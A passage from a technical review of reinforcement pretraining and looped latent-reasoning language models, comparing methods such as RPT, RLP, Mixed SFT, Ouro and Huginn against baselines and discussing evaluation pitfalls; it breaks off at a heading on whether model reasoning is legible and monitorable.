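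Averaging doesn't remove every distortion. Ranard found that when a forecast closely matches an equation for several tokens, the scorer assigns a high probability to the forecast's next token. If the paper's equation then continues in a different but equivalent form, the forecast receives a very large penalty, sometimes larger than a forecast that was never close would receive. Ranard limits this penalty by treating every token probability below about 13.5% as 13.5%.

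*From P(y|x) to P(y)* avoids the problem by using a method called PreRL, which rewards correct answers to reasoning problems, as RLVR does, but trains on the responses without the questions. This makes the reward verifiable, but PreRL gives up ordinary text, the main attraction of RLPT and PretrainZero. The paper also describes reinforcement learning on raw text as an effective warm-up for later training, so it objects only to the quality of the reward.

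The objection matters more for some texts than for others. The next line of a derivation often has only a few correct forms, and a judge or a likelihood score can identify most of them. In a novel or an opinion column, the reward depends much more on guessing what the particular writer happened to write.

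## Do the gains survive stronger baselines?

Researchers have mostly compared reinforcement pretraining with the starting model or with more next-token training on the same text, and both are easy to beat. Developers can already train models on worked solutions using less compute, so a more useful test is whether reinforcement pretraining still outperforms those methods.

Microsoft's RPT (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) was compared with an especially weak baseline. The baseline was RPT's 14-billion-parameter starting model after next-token training on the same competition problems and solutions, and few developers would train a reasoning model this way. The training lowered the model's accuracy on 200 test questions from 51.2% to 10.7%, and RLVR then raised it only to 13.0%. The RPT model scored 56.3% before RLVR and 58.3% after. The competition solutions are much more compressed than the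 long chains of thought the starting model had learned to write, so the extra training probably overwrote the habit that made it good at mathematics.

The largest gain that Dong and colleagues report also depends on the baseline. On MMLU-Pro, the RPT model scored 71.1% after thinking, nearly 23 points more than the starting model scored without thinking. When the starting model also thought first, it scored 68.9%, so RPT itself added 2.2 points. On SuperGPQA, the gain shrinks from 7.0 points to 2.9 when both models think first.

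### Fine-tuning on the same solutions

In *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?*, Tang and colleagues chose a much stronger rival. They started from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an Alibaba model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion process any one token. Their training data included plain worked solutions, which give only the finished steps, and long chains of thought. They compared three ways of using the plain solutions before RLVR:

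- In next-token reasoning, the model thinks and then predicts the next token of a solution, as in RPT.
- In next-sentence reasoning, it thinks and then predicts the next sentence, which is closer to Tencent's RLPT.
- In Mixed SFT, it trains on the solutions and the long chains of thought together in a single stage of ordinary fine-tuning.

After RLVR, Mixed SFT averaged 67.4 on six mathematics benchmarks. The two reinforcement-learning methods averaged 64.2 and 63.6, even though they used more than 60 times as much compute.

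Most of that compute presumably goes into generating thoughts. At the average length Tian and colleagues measured for RPT, eight attempts per position generate about 7,000 tokens for each token of text, while fine-tuning generates none.

Both reinforcement-learning methods outperformed SFT that didn't use the plain solutions, so the solutions contained something useful, but mixed SFT benefited more from them.

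Reinforcement learning is so slow that it covered far fewer tokens of the solutions than Mixed SFT did, so Mixed SFT might have won only because the model was trained on more of them. To check this, Tang and colleagues added a stage of next-token or next-sentence reasoning after Mixed SFT. If predicting a solution after thinking teaches anything that training on it directly does not, this stage should have raised the score after RLVR, but it added nothing. The test doesn't show how reinforcement learning would do with equal coverage, which would take even more compute.

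How the researchers arranged the fine-tuning mattered more than whether they used reinforcement learning. Tang and colleagues also trained a model on the plain solutions and the long chains in separate stages, which they call Sequential SFT. It scored 59.2 after RLVR, against 68.6 for Mixed SFT in the same comparison. The 68.6 differs slightly from the 67.4 above, so the two comparisons may not be on exactly the same scale. Even so, a researcher who had tried only Sequential SFT would probably have concluded that reinforcement learning was the better method.

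### Why the thoughts turned into templates

Tang and colleagues trace much of the problem to the choice of targets. Without reasoning, the model could predict nearly half of the tokens that counted as hard. A model can often predict a token correctly even when entropy is high. For example, if it gives one token a probability of 0.45 and spreads the rest evenly over 15 others, the entropy is about 2.2, well above the 1.5 that Dong and colleagues set as their threshold for hard tokens. Yet if the probabilities are accurate, the model's first choice will be right 45% of the time.

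On a token like this, the content of the thought hardly affects the reward. A careful derivation and an empty phrase lead to the same guess, and the derivation has more chances to go wrong. This probably explains why the thoughts shrank into templates that completed the nearest phrase instead of reconstructing the reasoning behind the solution.

The sample thought that Dong and colleagues published is already somewhat like this. The text is about calculating the length of a vector and breaks off after "we can go over some". The model lists common continuations, such as "examples", "steps" and "methods", and does no calculation.

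To keep the thoughts varied, Tang and colleagues tried training that preserved exploration, but it did not raise the final score. The templates therefore look more like a symptom than the cause of the weak result, since a model can't learn much from varied thoughts when the targets rarely need reasoning. Choosing better targets, as PretrainZero tries to do, might help more.

### Low scores before RLVR, high scores after it

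Tang and colleagues found that the model's scores dropped after mixed SFT, then recovered during RLVR and ended highest. Mixed SFT would have looked like a failure if they had stopped before RLVR. They also tracked how often the model's answers followed the required format, and concluded that the drop was a temporary effect of format.

Mixed SFT teaches a model to respond with either a short solution or a long chain of thought, and after this training the model may not use the format that the grader accepts. Suppose it uses that format half the time and is right in 70% of those cases. If the grader rejects everything else, the measured score will be 35%. RLVR rewards only answers that the grader accepts, so the model soon learns to use the accepted format consistently, and its score can double without any improvement in mathematics.

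More generally, scores before reinforcement learning are a poor guide to scores after it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RLVR. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Repeating the same SFT data more times raised a Qwen3 model's score after SFT but lowered its score after RLVR. Fine-tuning a Mistral model on only the shortest examples produced the fastest early gains but a significantly lower final score.

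Kang and colleagues found that the loss on unseen reasoning examples and pass@k for a large k predict performance after RLVR better than scores straight after training do. A method with good early scores may therefore have taught the model to give short, tidy answers, which RLVR cannot improve much.

### When no teacher has written the reasoning

Mixed SFT needs long chains of thought, which usually come from a stronger model, so a developer who has only questions and answers can't use it directly. Tang and colleagues also left NVIDIA's information-gain reward and general web text out of their experiments.

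*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on training without a teacher. The researchers trained two Llama models and a Mistral model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 200,000 question-answer pairs without reasoning traces. The SFT baseline learned the answers directly. Their method, Native Reasoning Training, resembles RLP but rewards a thought for making a whole reference answer more likely. It clearly outperformed SFT, especially on complex reasoning.

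Their work also suggests why some rewards lead to collapse. An answer has many tokens, so the reward has to combine many probabilities into one number. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine easy tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, and one hard token with a probability of 0.05. A thought that works out the hard token raises that token's probability to 0.50, but interferes with predicting the easy tokens, lowering the probability of each to 0.90.

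| How the reward combines the probabilities | Without the thought | With the thought |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Sum, with each token weighted by 1 / its probability without a thought | 10.0 | 18.5 |

The ordinary average gives this useful thought no credit, so an empty thought scores just as well. Wang and colleagues blame this weakness for the collapse they saw in training. The geometric mean and the weighted sum both reward the thought, and training with such rewards was much more stable. For a single token, NVIDIA's information gain is the logarithm of the weighted sum. RLP may therefore resist collapse better than the exact-match reward does, so the results from Tang and colleagues may not apply to it.

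Native Reasoning Training has not been tested against a baseline as strong as Mixed SFT, though. Its SFT baseline had no reasoning to imitate and used far less compute, because it generated nothing during training. A stronger baseline would fine-tune the model on its own chains of thought, keeping only the ones that help.

### RLP on a 12-billion-parameter model

NVIDIA's results for RLP on its own Nemotron model show how much the timing of a test matters. The researchers trained a checkpoint of Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, taken after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, with RLP on another 250 million tokens. The baseline continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion tokens. *RLP* reports an average of 42.8% for the baseline and 61.3% for the RLP model, a lead of 18.5 points.

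Extra compute does not explain this lead. If RLP used as much compute per token as in NVIDIA's compute-matched test on Qwen, the RLP stage took about as much compute as ordinary training on 9 billion tokens, while the baseline was trained on 200 billion more tokens than the checkpoint.

NVIDIA then gave both models the same post-training. The RLP model's average lead shrank by about 85%, to 2.8 points, although NVIDIA describes the gains from RLP as compounding with post-training. Science had shown the largest early gain, at 23 points, but on one of the science averages in *RLP*, the RLP model now scored 64.8% and the baseline 66.9%.

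The surviving lead is similar across quite different experiments. RLP on Qwen3-1.7B and PretrainZero also kept leads of roughly 2 to 3 points, after early gains of between 6 and 11. The size of the early gain seems to depend mainly on how badly the starting model does on the tests. A lead of 2 or 3 points could still be worth having, but it is much smaller than the early gains.

### What the base model could already do

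A base model's score depends partly on how researchers ask the questions. In NVIDIA's RLP comparison, the Nemotron base model scored 54.1% on MMLU, but *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2*, the company's report on the model, gives 78.2%. The report also gives 64.0% on MMLU-Pro, with five solved examples in the prompt. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of four, so a model that scores 64% on it should score well above 54% on MMLU.

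The published base model had been trained on a further 18.9 billion tokens of long documents, but that can hardly account for the 24-point difference. The most likely cause is the format of the prompt and how the grader read the answers. After a bare question, a base model may write another question, or discuss the options without choosing one. Solved examples show the expected form of an answer. If the model could answer 78% of the questions correctly but the grader couldn't read about three in ten of its responses, it would score roughly 54%.

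RLP could therefore raise the score considerably just by getting the model to think briefly before committing to an answer. This would elicit knowledge the model already had. As with Quiet-STaR, the small amount of training text supports this reading, since 250 million tokens is only about one part in 80,000 of the model's earlier training data. That data also contained plenty of written reasoning, including about 8 billion tokens of logic and reading-comprehension questions for which DeepSeek-V3 wrote chains of thought.

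NVIDIA also found that RLP improved Qwen3-1.7B's average by 7 to 9% when trained on each of six kinds of text, including web pages with little obvious reasoning. *RLP* treats this as evidence that useful reasoning signals exist everywhere. The result fits elicitation at least as well, because a model could learn to think before it answers from almost any text, whereas gaining new knowledge or skills should depend more on the text's content.

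Similar problems affect other research on reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers and found that most reported much lower scores for the starting models than official or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the trained model scored below the properly tested starting model. One of the seven papers reported that random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 points for correct rewards. Such rewards often failed with Llama and OLMo models, however. Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few solved examples, which requires no training.

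The evidence supports elicitation as the main source of the 18.5-point lead, but it doesn't prove that RLP only elicits abilities the model already had, and it leaves open what produced the last 2.8 points. The higher MMLU score comes from a different test set-up, in which the RLP model might also have scored higher. The lead may have shrunk because post-training brought out abilities the baseline already had, or because it taught the baseline something new that the RLP model had learned earlier.

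### What a decisive comparison would need

The experiment should start every method from the same checkpoint, preferably one trained on a corpus without model-written reasoning, and give each method the same documents and total compute. The total should include the compute used to generate thoughts that training discards. The baselines should include Mixed SFT and, for developers without a teacher, fine-tuning on the model's own best thoughts.

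Adding better data can also be a strong baseline. When NVIDIA's researchers replaced 5% of a 100-billion-token training run with their logic and reading questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score rose from 44.2% to 56.4% with only ordinary next-token training. Its MMLU score rose only from 72.7% to 73.0%, so much of the MMLU-Pro gain may have come from practice with difficult multiple-choice questions.

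To measure elicitation, researchers should test every model with a bare prompt and with solved examples. If the trained model's lead disappears when both models see examples, the training mostly taught it the format. In their experiments on early checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues sensibly tried different numbers of examples for the base models and used eight, which worked best, while the trained models received none. A second control would apply the same reinforcement learning with random rewards. Any gain that also appears with random rewards can't come from learning which thoughts help.

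The main measurement should come after each model has been post-trained until it stops improving. Evidence of a new ability would also require, for example, problems that the starting model fails even with many attempts and solved examples, and that need methods the later training does not teach. The floor puzzles allowed this test on a small scale, but it is much harder to arrange for a model trained on the web.

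The comparison would also need many repeated runs. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used in the evaluation. Scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points and varied most on small competition sets. Changing only the hardware moved AIME scores by up to 8%. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. A study of training methods should also repeat the training, since reinforcement learning can succeed with one seed and fail with another.

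More runs can't make up for too few problems. If two models each solve about 60% of problems and answer each one once, a benchmark needs roughly 2,100 problems for a 3-point gap to be twice its standard error. Testing both models on the same problems lowers that number, but AIME has only 30.

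## Pretraining models to reason in hidden states

A model can also do extra computation before each token without writing a thought. Developers then don't have to sample or judge any text, and they can usually keep the ordinary next-token loss, so they have used these methods on many more pretraining tokens than RPT or RLP. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2025) used extra hidden computation throughout 7.7 trillion tokens of training, while NVIDIA's RLP run on its Nemotron model used 250 million tokens.

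### Pause tokens and fed-back vectors

The simplest design adds blank tokens. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a model a "pause" token that carries no meaning but goes through the network like any other, so each pause gives the model another set of vectors to compute with. During pretraining, they scattered about 205 pauses through each 2,048-token sequence and did not train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses after each question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

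A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way beat an ordinary one on eight of nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. When the pauses appeared only in fine-tuning, the gains were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. This is one of the few direct comparisons between making a change in pretraining and making the same change later, and the change worked better in pretraining.

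The small gain in arithmetic fits the design. All the pauses pass through the same stack of layers, so they add working space but don't let the model carry out more steps in sequence. The baker's problem needs sequential steps, because the multiplication has to come before the subtraction.

*PonderLM* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2026) lengthens the sequence of steps by running the model more than once for each token. Between runs, the model averages the input vectors of all the words in its vocabulary, weighted by the probabilities it has just predicted, and uses the result as its next input instead of choosing one word. If it gives "rolls" a probability of 0.6, "buns" 0.3 and "loaves" 0.1, the next input is a blend in those proportions, whereas a written thought would have to use one of the three. *PonderLM-2* feeds back the last hidden state instead, which doesn't have to be a blend of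 word vectors.

Zeng and colleagues report that their 2.8-billion-parameter model outperforms the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an older family of open models, and rivals the 12-billion one. This compares the models by number of parameters, but a single extra run per token already makes a 2.8-billion-parameter model do about as much arithmetic as one with 5.6 billion. *AdaPonderLM* (2026) lets the model stop the extra runs earlier on some tokens, which saves about 10% of the computation at test time with little loss of quality.

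### One token through four loops

Looped models reuse layers inside the network. *Solve the Loop* (2026) writes the general design as

$$\tilde{x}=P(x),\qquad h_{t+1}=R(h_t,\tilde{x}),\qquad p=C(h_T)$$

P turns the text into vectors, R is the block of layers that repeats, using the same parameters in every loop, and C turns the final hidden state into next-token probabilities. Some models start from random noise and feed the text back in at each loop. Others, including Zhu and colleagues' Ouro models, start from the text's vectors and pass them repeatedly through the whole stack of layers.

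Suppose an Ouro model is given the baker's question and must predict "15". In each loop, the vector at the position where it makes this prediction takes in information from the vectors at earlier positions, which are also updated in that loop. After each loop, the model can make a prediction, and a small added network called the exit gate gives a probability λ of stopping there. The numbers below are invented.

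| Loop | Probability of "15" | Loss | λ | Chance of stopping at this loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.36 | none | 0.25 |

The chance of stopping at loop 3 is the chance of getting that far, 0.9 × 0.7, times 0.60. The last loop gets the remaining probability. At test time, the model stops as soon as the running total of the last column reaches a threshold that the user sets. The total is 0.75 after three loops, so the model stops there if the threshold is 0.5 and uses all four loops if it is 0.9.

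The pretraining loss is the average of the four losses, weighted by the chances in the last column, which gives 1.02 here. It also includes a small bonus for spreading those chances out. Without this bonus, the gate would drift towards always using the last loop. Later loops predict better, so they get more weight and therefore more training, which makes them predict better still.

Zhu and colleagues then freeze the model and train only the gate. If a loop lowered the loss by more than about 0.005, the gate learns to continue. In the example, the third loop lowered the loss by 1.10, so this training would teach the gate to continue to a fourth. On MMLU, the extra training added about 2 to 3 points of accuracy for most amounts of computation. The much simpler rule of stopping when the hidden state has almost stopped changing came within 1 or 2 points of the trained gate.

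### Huginn: many loops through four layers

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, on about 800 billion tokens. Huginn has two initial layers, four that it runs in a loop, and two final layers. The number of loops varied randomly during training, with an average of 32. At 32 loops, the model is effectively 132 layers deep. To save memory, the researchers backpropagated through only the last eight loops.

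Their first two attempts failed. In one, repeatedly mixing information made the hidden states at every position nearly identical. In the other, the loss went down, but the model had learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, so it predicted equally well with 1 loop and with 32. A falling loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a looped model uses its loops. A different arrangement of normalisation layers and a lower learning rate solved the problem.

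Huginn, which has no exit gate, stops looping when the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities from successive loops falls below 0.0005. The prediction has settled by then, but it can still be wrong.

Huginn scored 34.8% on GSM8K with a chain of thought when it ran 32 loops, and zero when it ran one. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that passes through the middle layers only once. After 180 billion training tokens, that version scored 1.8% and Huginn scored 9.0%. Huginn did far more computation per token, so its gain could come from looping or just from the extra computation.

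Published models allow a rough compute-matched comparison. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much arithmetic per token as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. Multiplying the arithmetic per token by the number of training tokens gives a measure of total computation.

| Model | Parameters × tokens, relative to Huginn | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 32 loops | 1.0 | 34.8% | 31.4% |
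| OLMo 7B, July 2024 | 0.8 | 28.9% | 50.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.1 | 61.9% | 60.6% |

With similar computation, Huginn was somewhat better at mathematics than the earlier OLMo and much worse on knowledge, and OLMo 2 beat it at both. OLMo 2 had better data, while Huginn was trained in a single academic run on an untested data mixture with a lot of mathematics and code. Looping made less difference than other choices in the training recipe.

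### Ouro: four loops at a larger scale

Ouro comes in two sizes, 1.4 billion parameters with 24 layers and 2.6 billion with 48. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops, but the loss spiked, and after 3 trillion tokens they reduced the number to four. The table compares the Ouro base models with Alibaba's Qwen3 base models.

| | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3-4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
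| Training tokens | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion | 7.7 trillion | 36 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model does roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model. Its results against Qwen3-4B therefore show a saving in memory, not in computation per token. Training it still took less than half as much total computation as training Qwen3-4B, because it was trained on much less text.

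The data could account for much of that. Ouro's last training stage used 90 billion tokens of questions and answers, some with written chains of thought, and an earlier stage included another 135 billion tokens of SFT-style data. Similar data raised base models' mathematics scores in NVIDIA's experiments without any looping.

The large lead on MATH-500 also looks unreliable. In the same evaluation, Google's Gemma3 1B scored 41.0 on MATH-500 but 2.1 on GSM8K, which has much easier problems, while Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 17.6 on MATH-500 and 60.7 on GSM8K. Scores like these probably reflect both the models' mathematical ability and how well the grader could parse their answers.

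Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments are easier to interpret. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on invented biographies and measured how much each could memorise. Models with and without loops stored about 2 bits per parameter, so looping did not help them hold more facts.

They then trained small models to solve arithmetic problems such as (4 × 6 + 14) modulo 23, which is 15, without writing out any steps. On expressions with up to 24 operations, a three-layer model scored 11.0%, and the same model looped four times scored 92.2%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does as much computation as the looped one but has four times as many separately trained layers, scored 34.8%. The advantage depended on how many layers were looped and how many times, since six layers looped twice scored 35.1%.

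### What loops can compute

Theory explains why a few repeated layers can be enough. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) proved that a single layer looped about log₂ n times can combine n items under the operation of any fixed finite group. Computing parity is one example. To find the parity of eight bits, the first loop combines them in pairs, the second combines the four results and the third combines the last two. A model that writes out a running parity needs eight sequential steps, one per bit, while the looped layer needs only three loops because each works on all positions at once.

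Not every calculation splits up this way. Saunshi and colleagues proved that, in general, a looped model can reproduce m steps of another model's chain of thought with m loops, given m blank tokens as working space and a slightly larger network. Hidden steps can therefore do what written steps do, but this construction needs one loop per written token. Replacing a 1,000-token chain this way would take 1,000 loops, while Ouro has four.

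The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. In experiments on simple tasks, training did find them. Saunshi and colleagues trained models to add 32 three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. A model with one layer got 0.0% right, one that looped a single layer 12 times got 99.6%, and one with 12 separate layers got 100%.

They also pretrained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. In the table below, every model except the two shallow ones does the same amount of arithmetic per token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The closed-book questions test memorised facts, and the "primitives" are short puzzles such as "a = 1, b = 2, c = a, d = b; what is d?"

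| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book questions | Math word problems | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The looped models predicted text worse than the 24-layer model and remembered fewer facts, as expected with so many fewer parameters. But both beat it on the primitives, and the 12-layer looped model also beat it on word problems. This complicates the hope that next-token prediction will teach reasoning, because the model with the lower loss reasoned worse. Choosing an architecture by loss alone would have meant rejecting the looped models.

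### What an extra loop is worth

Applying a block of layers again costs as much arithmetic as applying a new block, but adds no parameters. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) measures what is lost by fitting this formula to models with one, two, four and eight loops:

$$L = E + A\left(N_{\text{once}}+r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}\right)^{-\alpha}+B\,D^{-\beta}$$

L is the loss, D is the number of training tokens, and r is the number of loops. N_rec counts the parameters inside the loop and N_once counts those outside it, while E, A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The exponent φ determines how much looping helps. If φ were 1, another loop would be as good as adding new layers, and if φ were 0, looping would not help at all.

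A 410-million-parameter model with four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million parameters but took as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. If training compute is proportional to the number of parameters a model applies to each token, these rounded figures imply that a little under half of the 410 million parameters are in the loop and that φ is about 0.45. Doubling the number of loops then doubles the compute used by the looped part but makes that part equivalent to only about 1.4 times as many parameters.

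Even this may overstate the benefit of many loops, because r raised to any positive power grows without limit. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026), which studies models whose layers use only some of their parameters for each token, proposes a formula in which looping can never add more than a fixed multiple of the looped parameters. Its data stop at 16 loops, so this limit is an extrapolation.

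These laws predict loss, the measure on which looping does worst. A looped model that predicts text as well as a 580-million-parameter model could match a larger one on the word problems that Saunshi and colleagues used. But a developer with a fixed training budget and plenty of memory needs a strong reason to choose looping over adding layers. The case for looping is better when the model has to fit on a phone.

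Looping also slows generation and uses more memory. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop delays every token by another full pass through the shared block. A Transformer also stores vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and a looped model normally stores a set for each loop. Zhu and colleagues found that Ouro can keep only the last loop's vectors while generating text, which cuts this storage to a quarter. This barely changes GSM8K accuracy (78.9% to 78.8%), but MATH-500 accuracy falls by 2 points. Keeping only the first loop's vectors lowers GSM8K accuracy to 18.7%.

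### More loops at test time

Looping is appealing partly because a user could run more loops on a harder problem, much as they might let a model write a longer chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro with up to eight loops, twice as many as it used at the end of its training. The 2.6-billion-parameter "Thinking" model in the table was also trained with SFT on written reasoning.

| Loops | MMLU, base model | OlympiadBench, Thinking model | AIME 2024, Thinking model |
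|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
| 3 | 73.6 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 6 | 73.8 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Accuracy peaked at three or four loops and then fell, gently on MMLU and steeply on competition problems. The fall may be steeper on competition problems because they require long answers, which give slightly worse predictions at each token more chances to cause a mistake.

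Huginn works better across different numbers of loops, presumably because the number varied so widely in training. It nearly reaches its best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, after 8 loops, but it benefits from more loops on harder tasks or when the prompt contains more information. On one set of science questions, its score levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples in the prompt and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. However, *Parcae* (2026) found that small models trained with more loops on average also need more loops at test time to reach the same quality.

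Shomali, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *LoopMTP*, give two reasons why extra loops can be wasted or harmful. A later loop can overwrite a prediction that was already right, and successive loops can end up doing nearly the same thing. Their method therefore gives each loop a different training target. Training pushes the hidden state in loop 2 towards the vector of the word two places ahead, in loop 3 towards the word three places ahead, and so on. A learned weighting then combines all the loops so that none erases another.

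This method kept training stable with up to 15 loops in a 260-million-parameter model trained on 6.8 billion tokens. The model's average accuracy on seven tests was 48.5% with three loops and 50.0% with nine, compared with 46.3% for a slightly larger model without loops. Going from three loops to nine added 1.5 points but roughly tripled the computation. The method seems better at preventing damage from extra loops than at making them useful.

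### Hidden steps beside written ones

No pretrained looped model has yet made written reasoning unnecessary. Ouro's best competition results come from its Thinking models, which were fine-tuned on 8.3 million supervised examples, mostly in mathematics and code. These models write long chains of thought and run four loops for each token. Huginn also writes out its steps in the test where it scores 34.8% on GSM8K. In both cases, the hidden computation improves each written step.

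*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) does try to replace written reasoning, by fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B to solve programming problems. The model refines 64 hidden vectors together over two loops and then writes the program. Training still requires written reasoning, because the model learns from vectors that a separate network extracts from it. The model averaged 63.6% on four coding tests, against 63.2% for a model fine-tuned to write its reasoning first, and began its answer about 36 times sooner.

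Matching written reasoning means little on these tests, however, because a model fine-tuned to give the program without any reasoning scored 62.7%. The number of loops also made little difference. A simpler version of the method scored 62.9% with one loop, 63.2% with three and 61.7% with eight. A convincing replacement for written reasoning would need to match a long chain of thought on problems where the chain adds tens of percentage points.

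### Reinforcement learning on hidden steps

Zhu and colleagues also tried RLVR on Ouro after SFT, without significant gains. In one attempt, the model generated its answers with all four loops, but the researchers computed the loss at the loop where the gate would have stopped, so the update was based on a different computation from the one that had produced the text. In another, they used four loops for both generation and the loss. Training ran normally but did not improve on SFT, perhaps because extensive SFT had left such small models little room to improve.

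*LoopRPT* instead applies the idea of Microsoft's RPT to the loops. Reinforcement learning needs different attempts to compare, but a model like Ouro goes through the same hidden states each time it reads the same text. As the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes it, LoopRPT gets different attempts by disturbing the hidden states with random noise. If one disturbed run gives "15" a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.1, a reward for predicting the real text can favour the states in the first run. LoopRPT aims to reach a good prediction in fewer loops. Dropping from four loops to three would save a quarter of the looped computation.

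It is less clear why LoopRPT needs reinforcement learning. RPT and RLP need it because a written thought is a series of discrete word choices, and the gradient of the next-token loss can't pass back through them. Hidden states are continuous, so the gradient can pass back through every loop and show directly how each should change. Ouro's pretraining already works this way and trains early loops to predict well. The fair control for LoopRPT is therefore to continue Ouro's next-token training on the same text, with the same total computation, counting the computation LoopRPT uses for its noisy runs.

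The control must also be a model that its own training hasn't damaged. Next-token training on competition solutions badly damaged the baseline in Microsoft's RPT experiments, and LoopRPT uses the same small set of problems. If LoopRPT beat a control damaged in this way, the result would show that it avoids the damage, not that it teaches reasoning. The choice of problems also makes it hard to accept the survey's description of LoopRPT as shaping reasoning "from the very beginning of the lifecycle".

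In *Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining*, Subbaraj, Abbes and colleagues propose a smaller change called RLRP. They add a compact module to an ordinary model and run the module several times on every token. Each run refines a hidden state and makes a prediction, and the next-token loss applies to every prediction. On text that involves reasoning, a "soft" reward also raises the probability of the true next token, and an optional penalty applies when later runs predict no better than the first.

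This reward is very close to the loss it supplements. Like REINFORCE, it raises the probability itself instead of its logarithm, so it gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. That may make training steadier, but it helps less with hard tokens.

### Reasoning or extra depth?

The sceptical view is that a looped model is just a deep network with identical layers, and most of the results fit. Ouro does badly after one loop and declines again by eight, as one would expect of a network cut short or run beyond the depth it was trained for. Loops are a poor substitute for new layers when measured by loss. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with the logarithm of effective depth whether the depth came from loops or new layers, so each doubling of depth improved accuracy by about the same amount.

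Depth alone doesn't explain why a looped model can beat an ordinary model of equal depth that has more parameters. Saunshi and colleagues also trained a 24-layer model without loops, but added a term to the loss that pushed each block of four layers to resemble the next. This model had the same depth, computation and number of parameters as the ordinary one, and almost the same perplexity (7.38 against 7.40), but it scored 36.4 instead of 29.3 on word problems and 57.2 instead of 47.5 on the primitives. Something about repeating the same operation therefore helps, even when the number of operations stays the same.

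A likely reason is that a repeated block has to learn a step that works at any point in a calculation. An ordinary network can learn to follow a link in layer 5 and still have to learn it again in layer 9, while a looped network learns it once. That would help with following links and with arithmetic but not with storing facts, which matches both Saunshi and colleagues' results and Zhu and colleagues' controlled experiments.

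Learning reusable steps is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, but the evidence that models learn them is uneven and comes mostly from short puzzles and small models. A weaker version of the same loss term lowered the score on the primitives to 42.5. Among the looped models, the four-layer one did best on the primitives but worst on word problems.

The number of loops a model uses is not a good sign of reasoning either. Under its stopping rule, Huginn used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. If loops were steps in a calculation, the mathematics should need more. The count may reflect how long the model's prediction keeps shifting between plausible answers. To tell the two apart, researchers have to examine the hidden states during the loops, for example to check whether a 24 appears before the 15.

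## Can the learned reasoning be read?

A better score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. People can read a written thought, but it may have little to do with the prediction that follows. Hidden-state reasoning produces no words to read. Researchers need experiments to find out whether written thoughts match what the model does.

### Legible, faithful and monitorable

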